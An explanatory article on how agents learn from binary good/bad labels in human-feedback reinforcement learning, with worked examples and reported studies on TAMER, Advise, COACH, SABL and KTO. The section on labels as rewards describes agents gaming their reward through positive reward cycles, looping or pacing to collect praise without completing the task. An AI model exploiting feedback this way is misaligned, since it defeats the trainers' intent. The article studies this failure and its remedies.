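# Learning preferences from binary labels of desirable behaviour

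## Binary labels and where they come from

A binary label marks a single piece of behaviour as good or bad, desirable or undesirable, or pass or fail. A person or a program assigns the label, and the behaviour can be one movement of a robot, a whole game of Tetris or an answer from a language model. Researchers use such labels to teach an artificial agent what people want when nobody knows how to write the goal as a formula. Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a branch of machine learning in which people's reactions, rather than a score programmed beforehand by an engineer, define the agent's goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls an explicit judgment of one behaviour "critique" and distinguishes it from a comparison, in which the person judges several behaviours against each other.

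Papers on comparisons often use the word "binary" too, because the question "which of these two is better?" also has two possible answers. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) is an example. But a comparison gives different evidence from a label on one behaviour.

### One cup, three routes

Suppose a robot has to bring a full cup of coffee from a kitchen counter to its owner at a table. The wall route follows the smooth floor along the wall, takes twenty seconds, and keeps the coffee level. The rug route crosses a rug and takes ten seconds, but the coffee slops up to the rim. The laptop route also takes ten seconds, but the cup passes over an open laptop and some coffee spills on the keyboard.

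To give binary labels, the owner watches one delivery at a time and marks it good or bad. She might mark the wall route good, the rug route good and the laptop route bad. These labels don't distinguish the wall route from the rug route. A stricter owner would mark the rug route bad, so her labels wouldn't distinguish it from the laptop route. The standard a behaviour must exceed to be marked good is the reference point, and people usually leave it unstated.

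An annotator could give numerical scores instead of binary labels, say 9, 7 and 1 out of 10. The scores show the order of the behaviours and roughly how far apart they are, provided she uses the scale consistently. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, represent both kinds of feedback as a function that assigns a trajectory a value from a set V. V is {1, 2, …, 10} for a rating and {−1, 1} for a binary label, which makes a binary label the coarsest possible score.

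In a pairwise comparison, the owner watches two deliveries and picks the better one. If she picks the wall route over the rug route, the robot learns that she prefers the wall route, which her labels did not show. It does not learn whether either delivery was acceptable, because she would have to pick one even if both had ended on the keyboard.

Finally, she could demonstrate the route by carrying the cup along the wall herself. This is evidence that the wall route is better than every other route she could have taken, including ones the robot has never tried. However, a demonstration requires her to be able to do the task, which is much harder for tasks such as a backflip.

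*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how much these kinds of evidence differ by treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set contains the two behaviours shown, and in a demonstration it contains every trajectory the person could have produced. The test case is a robot crossing a small grid with a rug in it, where the unknown goal consists of three weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the destination. A comparison of two paths that both reach the destination rules out goals that favour walking on the rug, but leaves open whether reaching the destination matters. A demonstration settles that as well, because the person could have taken paths that end elsewhere and did not.

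### States, rewards and advantages

Reinforcement learning has a standard vocabulary for such problems. The cup example needs only one decision, at the counter, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Term | Meaning | Formula | For the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The situation the agent is in | s | Robot at the counter, cup full |
| Action | What the agent does there | a | Set off along one of the routes |
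| Trajectory | The states and actions of one run | τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_H) | One delivery |
| Policy | The probability of each action in each state | π(s, a) | One third for each route |
| Reward | A number for taking an action in a state | R(s, a) | +5 for arriving, −6 for a spill |
| Return | The rewards of a trajectory added up | R(τ) = Σₕ γʰ R(sₕ, aₕ) | 3, 2 and −2 |
| Action value | Expected return after taking a now and following π from then on | Q(s, a) = E[R(τ)], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a | 3, 2 and −2 |
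| Value | Expected return from s under π | V(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Q(s, a) | 1 |
| Advantage | How much better a is than what π does on average in s | A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) | 2, 1 and −3 |

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Here it is 1, so they count in full. The returns come from an invented reward function: 5 points for arriving, minus 1 for every ten seconds, minus 2 for slopping and minus 6 for a spill. The wall route earns 5 − 2 = 3, the rug route 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 and the laptop route 5 − 1 − 6 = −2. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives the rewards as it acts. An agent that learns from feedback doesn't receive them, so it has to infer them from the owner's reactions or learn a policy without them.

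The advantage depends on the policy as well as on the action. A robot that picks its route at random gets 1 point on average, so the rug route has an advantage of +1. Once the robot learns to always take the wall route, its average is 3, and the rug route has an advantage of −1. For this reason, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) models human praise and blame as the advantage.

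For a language model, the state is the prompt, the policy is the model's probability distribution over outputs, and a trajectory is one complete output.

### The Bradley-Terry model

People do not choose consistently, least of all between things they like about equally. The usual way to allow for this is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It relies on the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability: σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is about 0.73 and σ(5) is about 0.993. According to the model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂ is

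P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)).

With the returns above, the owner picks the wall route over the rug route 73% of the time and over the laptop route 99.3% of the time. A single choice shows at most which of two routes has the higher return, but the frequencies over many choices also show how much higher it is. For example, if she picks the rug route over the wall route in 27% of repeated trials, the wall route's return must be 1 point higher.

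To train a reward model, one collects people's choices and looks for the reward function that makes them most probable. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how this is done for language models, which is by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred output and y_l the rejected one. If the learned function gives the observed choice a probability of 0.73, the loss for that choice is 0.31. If it gives 0.27, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the reward of y_w relative to that of y_l.

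The formula depends only on the difference between returns. Adding 100 to the return of all three routes changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies or show that even the wall route is good enough for the owner.

A binary label does bear on that, but it comes with no second trajectory whose reward can be subtracted. Jeon and colleagues use the behaviour that the person expected as the second trajectory. In their model, the probability of a "good" label is σ(β(R(τ) − R(τ_expected))), where β measures how reliably the person judges. With β = 1, an owner who expects the rug route labels it good half of the time, while an owner who expects the wall route labels the rug route good only 27% of the time, even though the robot and the reward function are the same in both cases. This model is one of several proposals, and its weakness is that only the owner knows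 the expected trajectory.

### Who or what gives the label

The simplest way to collect binary labels is to have a person press one of two keys. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had volunteers train a program to play Tetris by pressing "p" for approval and "n" for disapproval. While one piece was falling, the trainer judged where the previous piece had landed. Trainers could press a key repeatedly for emphasis, so the Tetris data are not strictly binary. For another task, driving a car up a hill as fast as possible, the instructions asked for single presses. Silence had no effect in either task, because the program updated itself only when it received feedback. Knox and Stone worried that trainers in the car task would settle for "good enough". To give them a reference point, the instructions had them first drive the car themselves until they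 had a clear idea of a nearly optimal run.

A supervisor who stops a robot also labels its behaviour, without meaning to teach it anything. In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a small wheeled robot travelled 17.4 kilometres of sidewalk over six hours while a person walked nearby with a remote control. When the robot hit an obstacle or entered the street or a driveway, or was about to, the person took over, put it back on the sidewalk and let it continue. Every half metre, the system stored the camera image, the steering command and one bit for whether the robot was still driving itself. The resulting 34,800 data points included 1,926 stops, about one every nine metres. A neural network then learned to predict stops from an image and a planned series of steering commands, and the robot chose commands that made a stop unlikely. Although nobody had specified the task, the robot navigated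 better than one trained to imitate good driving.

Kaufmann and colleagues consider emergency stops only a supplement to other feedback, because they are infrequent and contain little information about what the robot should have done. Stops probably sufficed on the sidewalk because they were common there and avoiding them was almost the whole task.

Other labels come from a check at the end of a task. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) at Physical Intelligence trained robots to install screws, fasten zip ties and plug in chargers and Ethernet cables, tasks that can require sub-millimetre precision. A human supervisor marked each attempt a success or a failure, and the robot received a final reward of 1 or 0. On a difficult screw insertion, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. The model the robots started from plans 50 actions for each second of movement. A ten-second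 attempt therefore has 500 actions but only one binary label, and the learning algorithm must work out which actions mattered.

Chatbot users label answers by clicking. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 model update. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted a heart reaction to a message from Meta's assistant as 1 and the absence of a heart as 0. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so nearly all of the zeros come from users who did nothing and did not necessarily disapprove.

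Some labels can be produced without a person judging each output. If a language model writes a program to sort lists, a script can run the program on fifty lists and record a pass if every result is in order. For a mathematics problem, a script can compare the model's final answer with a stored solution. Someone still has to choose the tests, and a program can pass them all but fail on other lists.

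### Why people collect them

The reasons for using binary labels instead of comparisons are mostly practical. A person can label a single behaviour as soon as it is over, whereas a comparison requires two behaviours that are comparable. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, starting conditions, and sometimes the task itself, vary from one run to the next. If a laptop was on the table on Monday and in a bag on Tuesday, its owner can easily say whether each delivery was fine, but her judgement of which was better would partly reflect where the laptop had been. A chatbot usually gives only one answer, so a comparison requires someone to generate another and persuade the user to read both.

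Many labels are also by-products of other activities. The sidewalk robot needed a safety monitor anyway, and people put hearts on messages for their own reasons. Ethayarajh and colleagues, whose method trains language models on outputs marked desirable or undesirable, describe such data as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences between outputs. They expected each example to provide a weaker signal and designed the method betting that the larger volume of data would make up for it.

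Comparisons still have an advantage over judgements of single behaviours, because the other behaviour serves as a baseline, which reduces bias and drift. People who judge a behaviour in isolation have no such baseline, and Kaufmann and colleagues consider consistency the main difficulty with this kind of feedback. It is less clear how much comparisons help the trained agent. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes the empirical benefits of pairing as inconsistent and cites Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues (2017), in which neither comparisons nor numerical values for single behaviours gave reliably better play. Because those experiments used numerical values rather than binary labels, they are only indirect evidence about binary labels.

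Suppose the owner marks the rug route bad. Research on binary labels addresses three questions about such a mark. The first is what she meant by it. She may have meant that the delivery fell short of a fixed standard, or that the robot had done better the day before. The second is what the robot can learn from this mark and others like it, which might be the numbers 3, 2 and −2, their order, or only a policy that earns fewer bad marks. The third is what the mark cannot convey however carefully she gives it, such as how bad the delivery was, whether she minded the slopping or the rug, and whether anyone else in the house would have minded.

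## What a trainer means by good or bad, and how an agent can learn from each meaning

When the owner of the coffee robot marks a delivery bad, the robot can conclude that the delivery fell short of her standard, but not what that standard is. Jeon and colleagues model the standard as the trajectory she expected, and she marks a delivery good with probability σ(β(R(τ) − R(τ_expected))).

The robot can use this formula to revise its beliefs about the reward function. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the owner minds slopping. The rug route is worth 2 if she minds and 4 if she doesn't, while the wall route is worth 3 either way. If she expected the wall route and β is 1, she marks the rug route bad 73% of the time if she minds slopping and 27% of the time if she doesn't. One bad mark therefore raises the probability that she minds from 50% to 73%. But if she expected the rug route,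 she would mark it bad half of the time either way, so the robot would learn nothing from the mark.

So the robot needs an assumption about what she expected, and researchers have made several. She might compare each delivery with the best possible one, which would make the rug route always bad. Or she might compare it with what the robot usually does, so that her label for the rug route can change as the robot learns. KTO, the method for training language models mentioned above, also needs such a standard and computes it from the model being trained. Trainers also differ in whether they judge a step's contribution to the whole task or only where the step ended.

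### Labels as rewards

The most literal approach turns "good" into +1 and "bad" into −1 and passes these numbers to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which looks for the policy with the highest total. It uses no expected trajectory. Jeon and colleagues call this interpretation naive. It breaks down in tasks with several steps, because an agent may be able to collect more praise by not finishing the task.

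Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) built an experiment around this problem in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house in the top right corner without entering the garden. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are the garden. The correct behaviour is to go up twice, then right twice.

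Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every incorrect one. The dog can walk up, up and right along the path, down two tiles into the garden, and left onto the tile where it started. It gets +1 for each of the three steps on the path, −1 for each of the two steps in the garden and +1 for leaving the garden, a total of +2, and can then start again. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the house is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, because the run ends there. Repeating the loop forever is worth 4.09. A dog that maximises reward will prefer the loop, which is an example of a positive reward cycle.

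To see whether people create such cycles, Ho and colleagues showed 39 participants every possible step on the grid, each taken by a different dog. Participants responded on a scale from −1, a mild electric shock, to +1, a few treats. Their feedback for the six-step loop added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 created at least one positive reward cycle. Thirty-five of them said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all, so they did not seem to think dogs would be indifferent to a positive total. The type of feedback made little difference. In a second group of 80 people, 36 of the 40 who could use shocks and treats created a cycle, as did 35 of the 40 who could only scold and praise.

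Another 180 people then trained dogs that each learned from feedback using one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised the sum of the feedback, and two treated it as evidence about which policy the trainer wanted. By the end of ten game days, dogs of every kind mostly kept to the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house. The others had found loops that their trainers kept rewarding. All six algorithms could learn the task from a simulated trainer that punished wrong turns and gave a large reward only at the house, but people rarely teach this way.

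Praise for intermediate steps is harmless if the extra reward for each step equals the discounted difference in a fixed "potential" between the states before and after it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes this condition for extra rewards in general. The potential can be pictured as the height of each tile. Leaving discounting aside, climbing earns as much as descending loses, so a round trip earns nothing. In the dog's task, the house would be the highest tile and the starting tile the lowest. Stepping out of the garden onto the starting tile would then be a step down, and the trainer would have to punish it. But people praise that step, because leaving the garden is the right thing to do.

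Trainers also differed in whether they judged progress. In the experiment with single steps, 15 of the 39 participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while 16 rewarded almost any step that ended on the path, even one that led away from the house. A dog can keep earning rewards from the second group by pacing back and forth on the path. Most of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they probably understood it. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first.

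Trainers cut back their praise as a dog improves. When a dog had done the task perfectly for seven days and then walked the six-step loop, trainers gave the loop an average reward of only +0.19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. But they still gave about +0.43 for each correct step on the path, so shorter loops could still yield a net positive reward.

A general tendency to praise makes the problem worse. According to *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), 17% of the participants in an experiment by Knox and Stone kept praising a Tetris program that played terribly. The participants who watched single steps showed no such tendency. Their average response was −0.03, perhaps because they saw each possible step exactly once and many of those steps were wrong.

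### Acting on predicted approval

Knox and Stone's own method, TAMER, avoids most of these loops by looking only one step ahead. It learns a function that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action in each state. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives the procedure in full. Whenever the trainer responds, the program adjusts its prediction in proportion to the difference between the predicted and actual feedback. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. TAMER acts as if its discount factor were 0, so a dog that learned this way would not enter the garden for the sake of later praise.

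The trainer therefore has to look ahead for the agent. If a robot must back away from a door to open it, the trainer has to approve of backing away, even though the robot is moving in the wrong direction. In effect, TAMER assumes that the trainer's feedback already includes the long-term value of each action. People also respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. A fast robot makes many decisions in that time, so TAMER divides each response among several recent actions.

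TAMER also learns to predict the size of the feedback, so praising a behaviour can make it less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They trained it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many rewards in quick succession, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. The rapid rewards had added up, so TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still. The single reward was smaller than predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving forward. To avoid this, a trainer would have to keep praising at the original rate long after the robot had learned the behaviour.

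### Labels as statements about the best action

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm that takes "right" to mean that an action is optimal in its state and "wrong" to mean that it is not, rather than treating the label as a quantity. Advise assumes that the trainer knows which actions are optimal but sometimes mislabels one by accident. The probability that a label is correct is C, the trainer's consistency.

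Suppose an action has received n₊ "right" labels and n₋ "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of these labels is Cⁿ⁺(1 − C)ⁿ⁻. If it isn't, the probability is (1 − C)ⁿ⁺Cⁿ⁻. Before any labels arrive, Advise considers both possibilities equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the action is optimal is the first expression divided by the sum of the two. Many of the factors cancel, and only the surplus of "right" labels, Δ = n₊ − n₋, remains:

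P(optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

For a trainer with C = 0.8, a single "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right. Two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If C is 0.5, the labels are random and the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how many there are.

Only the surplus of "right" over "wrong" labels counts, so ten "right" and eight "wrong" labels also give 0.94. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for people because someone who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again.

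When only one action in a state can be optimal, a label on one action also changes the probability that the others are optimal. Each action's probability of being optimal is then proportional to (C/(1 − C))^Δ, which is 4^Δ for C = 0.8. If the wall route has a surplus of two "right" labels, the rug route has no labels and the laptop route has one "wrong" label, the weights are 16, 1 and 0.25, and the probabilities are 93%, 6% and 1%. The laptop route is less probable than the rug route only because it has the extra label. Under this interpretation the owner would mark both the rug and laptop routes wrong, so Advise could not learn that spilling coffee on a laptop is worse than slopping it.

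Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, in which the agent also received the game's score. Advise multiplied the probability that an action was best according to the agent's experience by the probability that it was best according to the labels. The trainer was a program with access to the best action in every state, so the researchers could vary how often it gave a label and how often the label was correct. They compared Advise with reward shaping, which converts each label into points and adds them to the game's score, and with action biasing, which uses the points only when choosing an action. A score of 0 in the table means the agent did no better than one without a trainer, and 1 is the highest possible score.

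| Simulated trainer | Game | Advise | Reward shaping | Action biasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correctly | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Labels every action, 55% correctly | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always correctly | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
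| Labels 50% of actions, 80% correctly | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Advise did best in six of the eight tests. When the labels were barely better than chance, it mostly gave them little weight, while the other methods did much worse in Pac-Man than they would have without them. Part of this robustness came from the true value of C, which Griffith and colleagues gave to Advise but a real agent would not have. They had tuned the other methods for a perfect trainer. The simulated trainer also labelled actions exactly as Advise assumes.

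Two years later, *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the program with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers assumed a consistency of 0.7 for everyone. The volunteers provided better labels than a simulated trainer that knew one winning strategy, although the researchers had expected them to be worse. Over 1,000 games on one board, an agent averaged 426 points without labels, 444 with the simulated trainer's labels and 462 with the volunteers'. On another board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

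The simulated trainer had rejected every move that deviated from its own strategy, including moves that would have won the game in another way. The volunteers accepted several good strategies. So interpreting labels as statements about actions worked with real people, but they were not comparing each action with a single best one. They seem to have used "correct" to mean something closer to "good enough to win".

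### Labels as comparisons with current behaviour

Advise and TAMER assume that an action deserves the same label whenever the agent takes it. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that people's labels change as the agent's behaviour changes. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants learned beforehand whether their dog was bad, alright or good at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dogs behaved as described in the first two rounds, but in the third they all took the detour.

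The researchers compared the responses to the first step of that detour, which was the same for everyone. On a scale from −50 to 50, the step received an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. A binary label for this step would have changed from "good" to "bad" depending on how the dog had behaved before.

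Because of this pattern, MacGlashan and colleagues model people's feedback as the advantage. Suppose an agent can choose between three actions with Q-values of 0, 1 and 2. If it nearly always takes the worst action, its average Q-value is close to 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about +1. If it nearly always takes the best action, its average is close to 2 and the middle action has an advantage of about −1. A trainer who follows the advantage will praise the middle action at first and punish it later, switching when the agent's average passes 1. Such a trainer can also stop praising an action once the agent always takes it, because its advantage is then 0.

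The advantage fits the direction of the change better than it fits the three numbers. A dog that had always taken the detour was doing no worse than before, so its step had an advantage of 0, but it received the harshest feedback. The advantage predicts lower scores for the dogs that had got worse than for those that had stayed the same. The scores didn't follow that order, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. One explanation is that trainers expect progress, so someone who has corrected a dog for two rounds may be disappointed to see the same detour again. The reference point would then be the improved behaviour she hoped for, which Jeon and colleagues' formula allows but the advantage does not.

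The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH, skips the reward function and changes the policy directly. After each action it adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(s, a),

where f is the trainer's feedback and α sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction in which θ must change to make the action more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely and silence leaves it as it was.

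An agent might choose among the same three actions, with one adjustable score for each action and α = 1. If it takes the worst action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, its average is 0.3, and the middle action has an advantage of 0.7. When the agent tries the middle action and receives that advantage as feedback, the update raises the action's probability from 10% to 25%. Later in training, the agent takes the best action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so its average is 1.7 and the middle action has an advantage of −0.7. The same update now lowers the middle action's probability from 10% to 3%, because the agent usually does better.

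MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH reaches a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage. A binary label shows at most whether the advantage is positive or negative, so the proof does not directly apply to trainers who can only say "good" or "bad".

In the TurtleBot test, the trainer could give +1, +4 or −1. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and COACH applied each response to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simplest. In the back-and-forth task, it lost part of what it had learned about the ball when training moved on to the cylinder. The results show that COACH can work on a physical robot, but they don't show how well it would work for a member of the public, because the trainer was one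 of the researchers and knew what kind of feedback COACH needed.

### What silence means

Trainers often give no label. The volunteers who labelled Pac-Man games gave none about 30% of the time, even though the game paused after every move to let them respond. Advise and TAMER learn nothing about the trainer's wishes when the trainer gives no label.

That can waste information. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, point to dog trainers, who often give many treats and hardly any punishment. A dog that expects a treat for sitting learns something when it doesn't get one. In 227 online training sessions, they found that trainers usually responded to correct actions but not to incorrect ones in 125 sessions, and usually responded to both in 93. Trainers mostly punished errors and ignored correct actions in only six sessions, and rarely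 responded to anything in the remaining three.

An earlier paper from the same project, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, turns these habits into a model. The trainer first decides whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks it was correct, she praises it with probability 1 − μ₊ and otherwise stays silent. If she thinks it was incorrect, she punishes it with probability 1 − μ₋ and otherwise stays silent. The probability of silence is therefore

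- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct action, and
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after an incorrect one.

A trainer who errs 20% of the time, rarely withholds praise (μ₊ = 0.1) and rarely punishes (μ₋ = 0.9) is silent after 26% of correct actions and 74% of incorrect ones. If an action had an even chance of being correct, her silence lowers that chance to 26%, almost as much as an explicit punishment, which would lower it to 20%. A trainer who is equally ready to praise and to punish (μ₊ = μ₋ = 0.1) is silent after 10% of both correct and incorrect actions, so her silence carries no information. Explicit labels work as they do in Advise, with C = 1 − ε.

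The algorithm SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) uses this model with fixed values for μ₊ and μ₋, while I-SABL infers the trainer's habits from the data. If explicit labels have shown which actions are correct in some situations, I-SABL can use how often the trainer stayed silent after those actions to interpret her silence elsewhere.

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms by having people train an animated dog to chase rats away from a field. Rats appeared at 12 points around the field, and the dog had to run up, down, left or right to meet them. In the first study, SABL learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions. An algorithm similar to TAMER, which treated labels as numbers and ignored silence, did so in 17% of sessions, and one that counted silence as a reward of zero did so in 19%.

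SABL could not have gained anything from silence here, because the researchers had set μ₊ and μ₋ to the same value. Its lead must have come from how it handled explicit labels. It treated them as fallible evidence about the right action, and if a trainer pressed several keys in a row, it used only the last one, so she could correct a mistake.

The second study tested whether learning from a trainer's silence helps. I-SABL learned the full task in 50% of sessions and SABL in only 23%. SABL had done much better in the first study, and Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to the participants. This time they all came from dog-training forums, and people with dog-training experience tended to rely on praise alone. SABL ignored the many moments when they gave no feedback. Both studies were small. Only 71 of 126 users in the first and 26 of 43 in the second finished training at least one dog,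 and the results may not hold for less patient people. The task was also simple, since each action was right or wrong on its own and had no later consequences.

Researchers can tell trainers how the agent will interpret silence instead of inferring what the trainers mean by it. After the first round of labelling, Cederborg and colleagues told half of their volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. All the volunteers then labelled mirror images of the games they had seen before.

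Labels from the group whose silence meant disapproval were about as useful as before, with average scores of 459 and 410 on the two boards. Labels from the group whose silence meant approval were less useful, with average scores of 447 and 371. The instructions had probably changed this group's standard as well as the meaning of its silence, because they said to mark a move bad whenever Pac-Man could have done better, which is stricter than the standard the volunteers had used on their own. Its scores are almost the same as those from the simulated trainer, which had also rejected good moves because they were not the ones it would have made.

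### When the agent assumes the wrong meaning

Shah and colleagues compared TAMER, Q-learning and E-COACH under three kinds of feedback from simulated trainers. Q-learning is a standard method that treats feedback as reward and estimates the long-term value of each action. E-COACH is a version of COACH that gives less weight to later steps, as the discount factor requires. One trainer gave the immediate reward of each action, another gave 1 if the action matched the target policy and 0 if it didn't, and the third gave the advantage. Each algorithm had 150 attempts at a navigation task on a ten-by-ten grid. The results are averages over ten runs.

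| Algorithm | Immediate reward | Match with the target policy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Learned the task; proof of convergence | Learned the task; proof of convergence | Learned the task; proof of convergence |
| Q-learning | Learned the task; proof of convergence | Learned the task; proof of convergence | Learned the task; no proof |
| TAMER | Did poorly | Learned the task | Had difficulty |

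TAMER fails with immediate rewards because it considers only the next step, so it has no basis for choosing an action that brings no reward now but leads to a large one later. The reason it struggles with the advantage is less clear. In principle a greedy program should do well, since the best action always has the highest advantage, but the advantages it has to predict keep changing as the policy improves. Shah and colleagues note that TAMER has coped with advantage feedback in other experiments.

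E-COACH can handle all three because it credits each action with the sum of all the feedback that follows it, discounted for delay. With immediate rewards, this sum is the action's return. With advantages, the later feedback cancels out on average, because the advantages of a policy's own actions average zero. For example, the coffee robot's advantages of 2, 1 and −3 average 0 when it picks each route equally often. This leaves the action's own advantage, which is the signal COACH needs. The proofs guarantee convergence only to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the policy stops improving although better policies exist nearby.

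The original COACH lacks the discount, so it can settle on the wrong policy. In a small example from Shah and colleagues, going left leads to about 14 points in the long run and going right leads to 10 points sooner. Going right is better when the discount factor is below 0.6, but COACH goes left because it behaves as if the discount factor were 1.

Q-learning succeeds with the 1-or-0 trainer, while the virtual dogs that maximised reward found loops, because the dogs' labels stop when the task ends. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the labels go on forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always takes the right action then collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and it loses one of these terms for every wrong action. In the dog's task, the labels stop at the house, so four correct steps earn only 3.44. A dog that repeatedly steps forward for 1 point and back for 0 collects 5.26.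 An engineer who wants to use binary labels as rewards could therefore remove the incentive to loop by continuing to reward the agent after it has finished.

All of these simulated trainers were consistent, responded to every action and stuck to one kind of feedback. A person may start by praising any progress and become stricter later, like the trainer who praised and then punished the middle action. COACH can adapt to such a change, but Advise would treat the conflicting labels as mistakes. With C = 0.8, five early "good" labels raise its estimated probability that the middle action is optimal to 0.999, and the trainer then needs five "bad" labels to bring it back to 0.5.

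An agent could in principle infer which standard its trainer uses, much as I-SABL infers what her silence means. It would need her labels for the same action at different stages of training. If the labels change as the agent improves, she is probably comparing the action with the agent's current behaviour; if they stay the same, she is probably using a fixed standard. But if the agent's behaviour never changes, both standards can produce the same labels, however many she gives.

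## What labels reveal about the preferences behind them

Even an agent that knows which standard its trainer uses has to work out from her labels how much she values each behaviour. The simplest case is a trainer who makes no mistakes and approves every behaviour whose value to her exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose she asks a chatbot several times how to descale a kettle, and gets a vague answer worth 0 to her, a correct one worth 1 and a thorough one worth 3. If her threshold is 0.5, she always labels the vague answer bad and the other two good. As with the wall and rug routes, the chatbot can't tell from her labels which of the two good answers she prefers.

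### Several thresholds

Someone with a threshold of 2 would mark only the thorough answer good. If both people value the answers in the same way, their labels together give the full order. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, worked out how many people it takes to fully order n items this way. In their model, each item has a score between 0 and 1, and each person has a randomly drawn threshold and approves exactly the items that score above it. The model assumes that nobody makes mistakes and everyone agrees on the order, which may not be true of real people. The first person splits the items into two groups, and each later person splits at most one of the groups. Two items can be ordered only when somebody's threshold falls between their scores.

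It can take many people to find one whose threshold falls between two items' scores. If the scores were evenly spaced, about n log n people would be enough to order n items. But random scores usually include a few that are almost equal, and thresholds fall between them so rarely that the expected number of people needed for a perfect order is infinite. The number needed for a nearly perfect order is proportional to n². If scores and thresholds have the same distribution and 10,000 people rate 100 items, about one pair of neighbouring items remains unordered on average. A sorting algorithm can order the same 100 items with fewer than 600 comparisons, because in this model anyone can tell which of two items is better, whatever their threshold.

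The thresholds also have to fall in the same range as the items' scores. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 but almost all the items score above 0.9, the ranking takes roughly ten times as many people. Unless the labellers are strict, a well-trained model creates this mismatch because nearly all its outputs are good.

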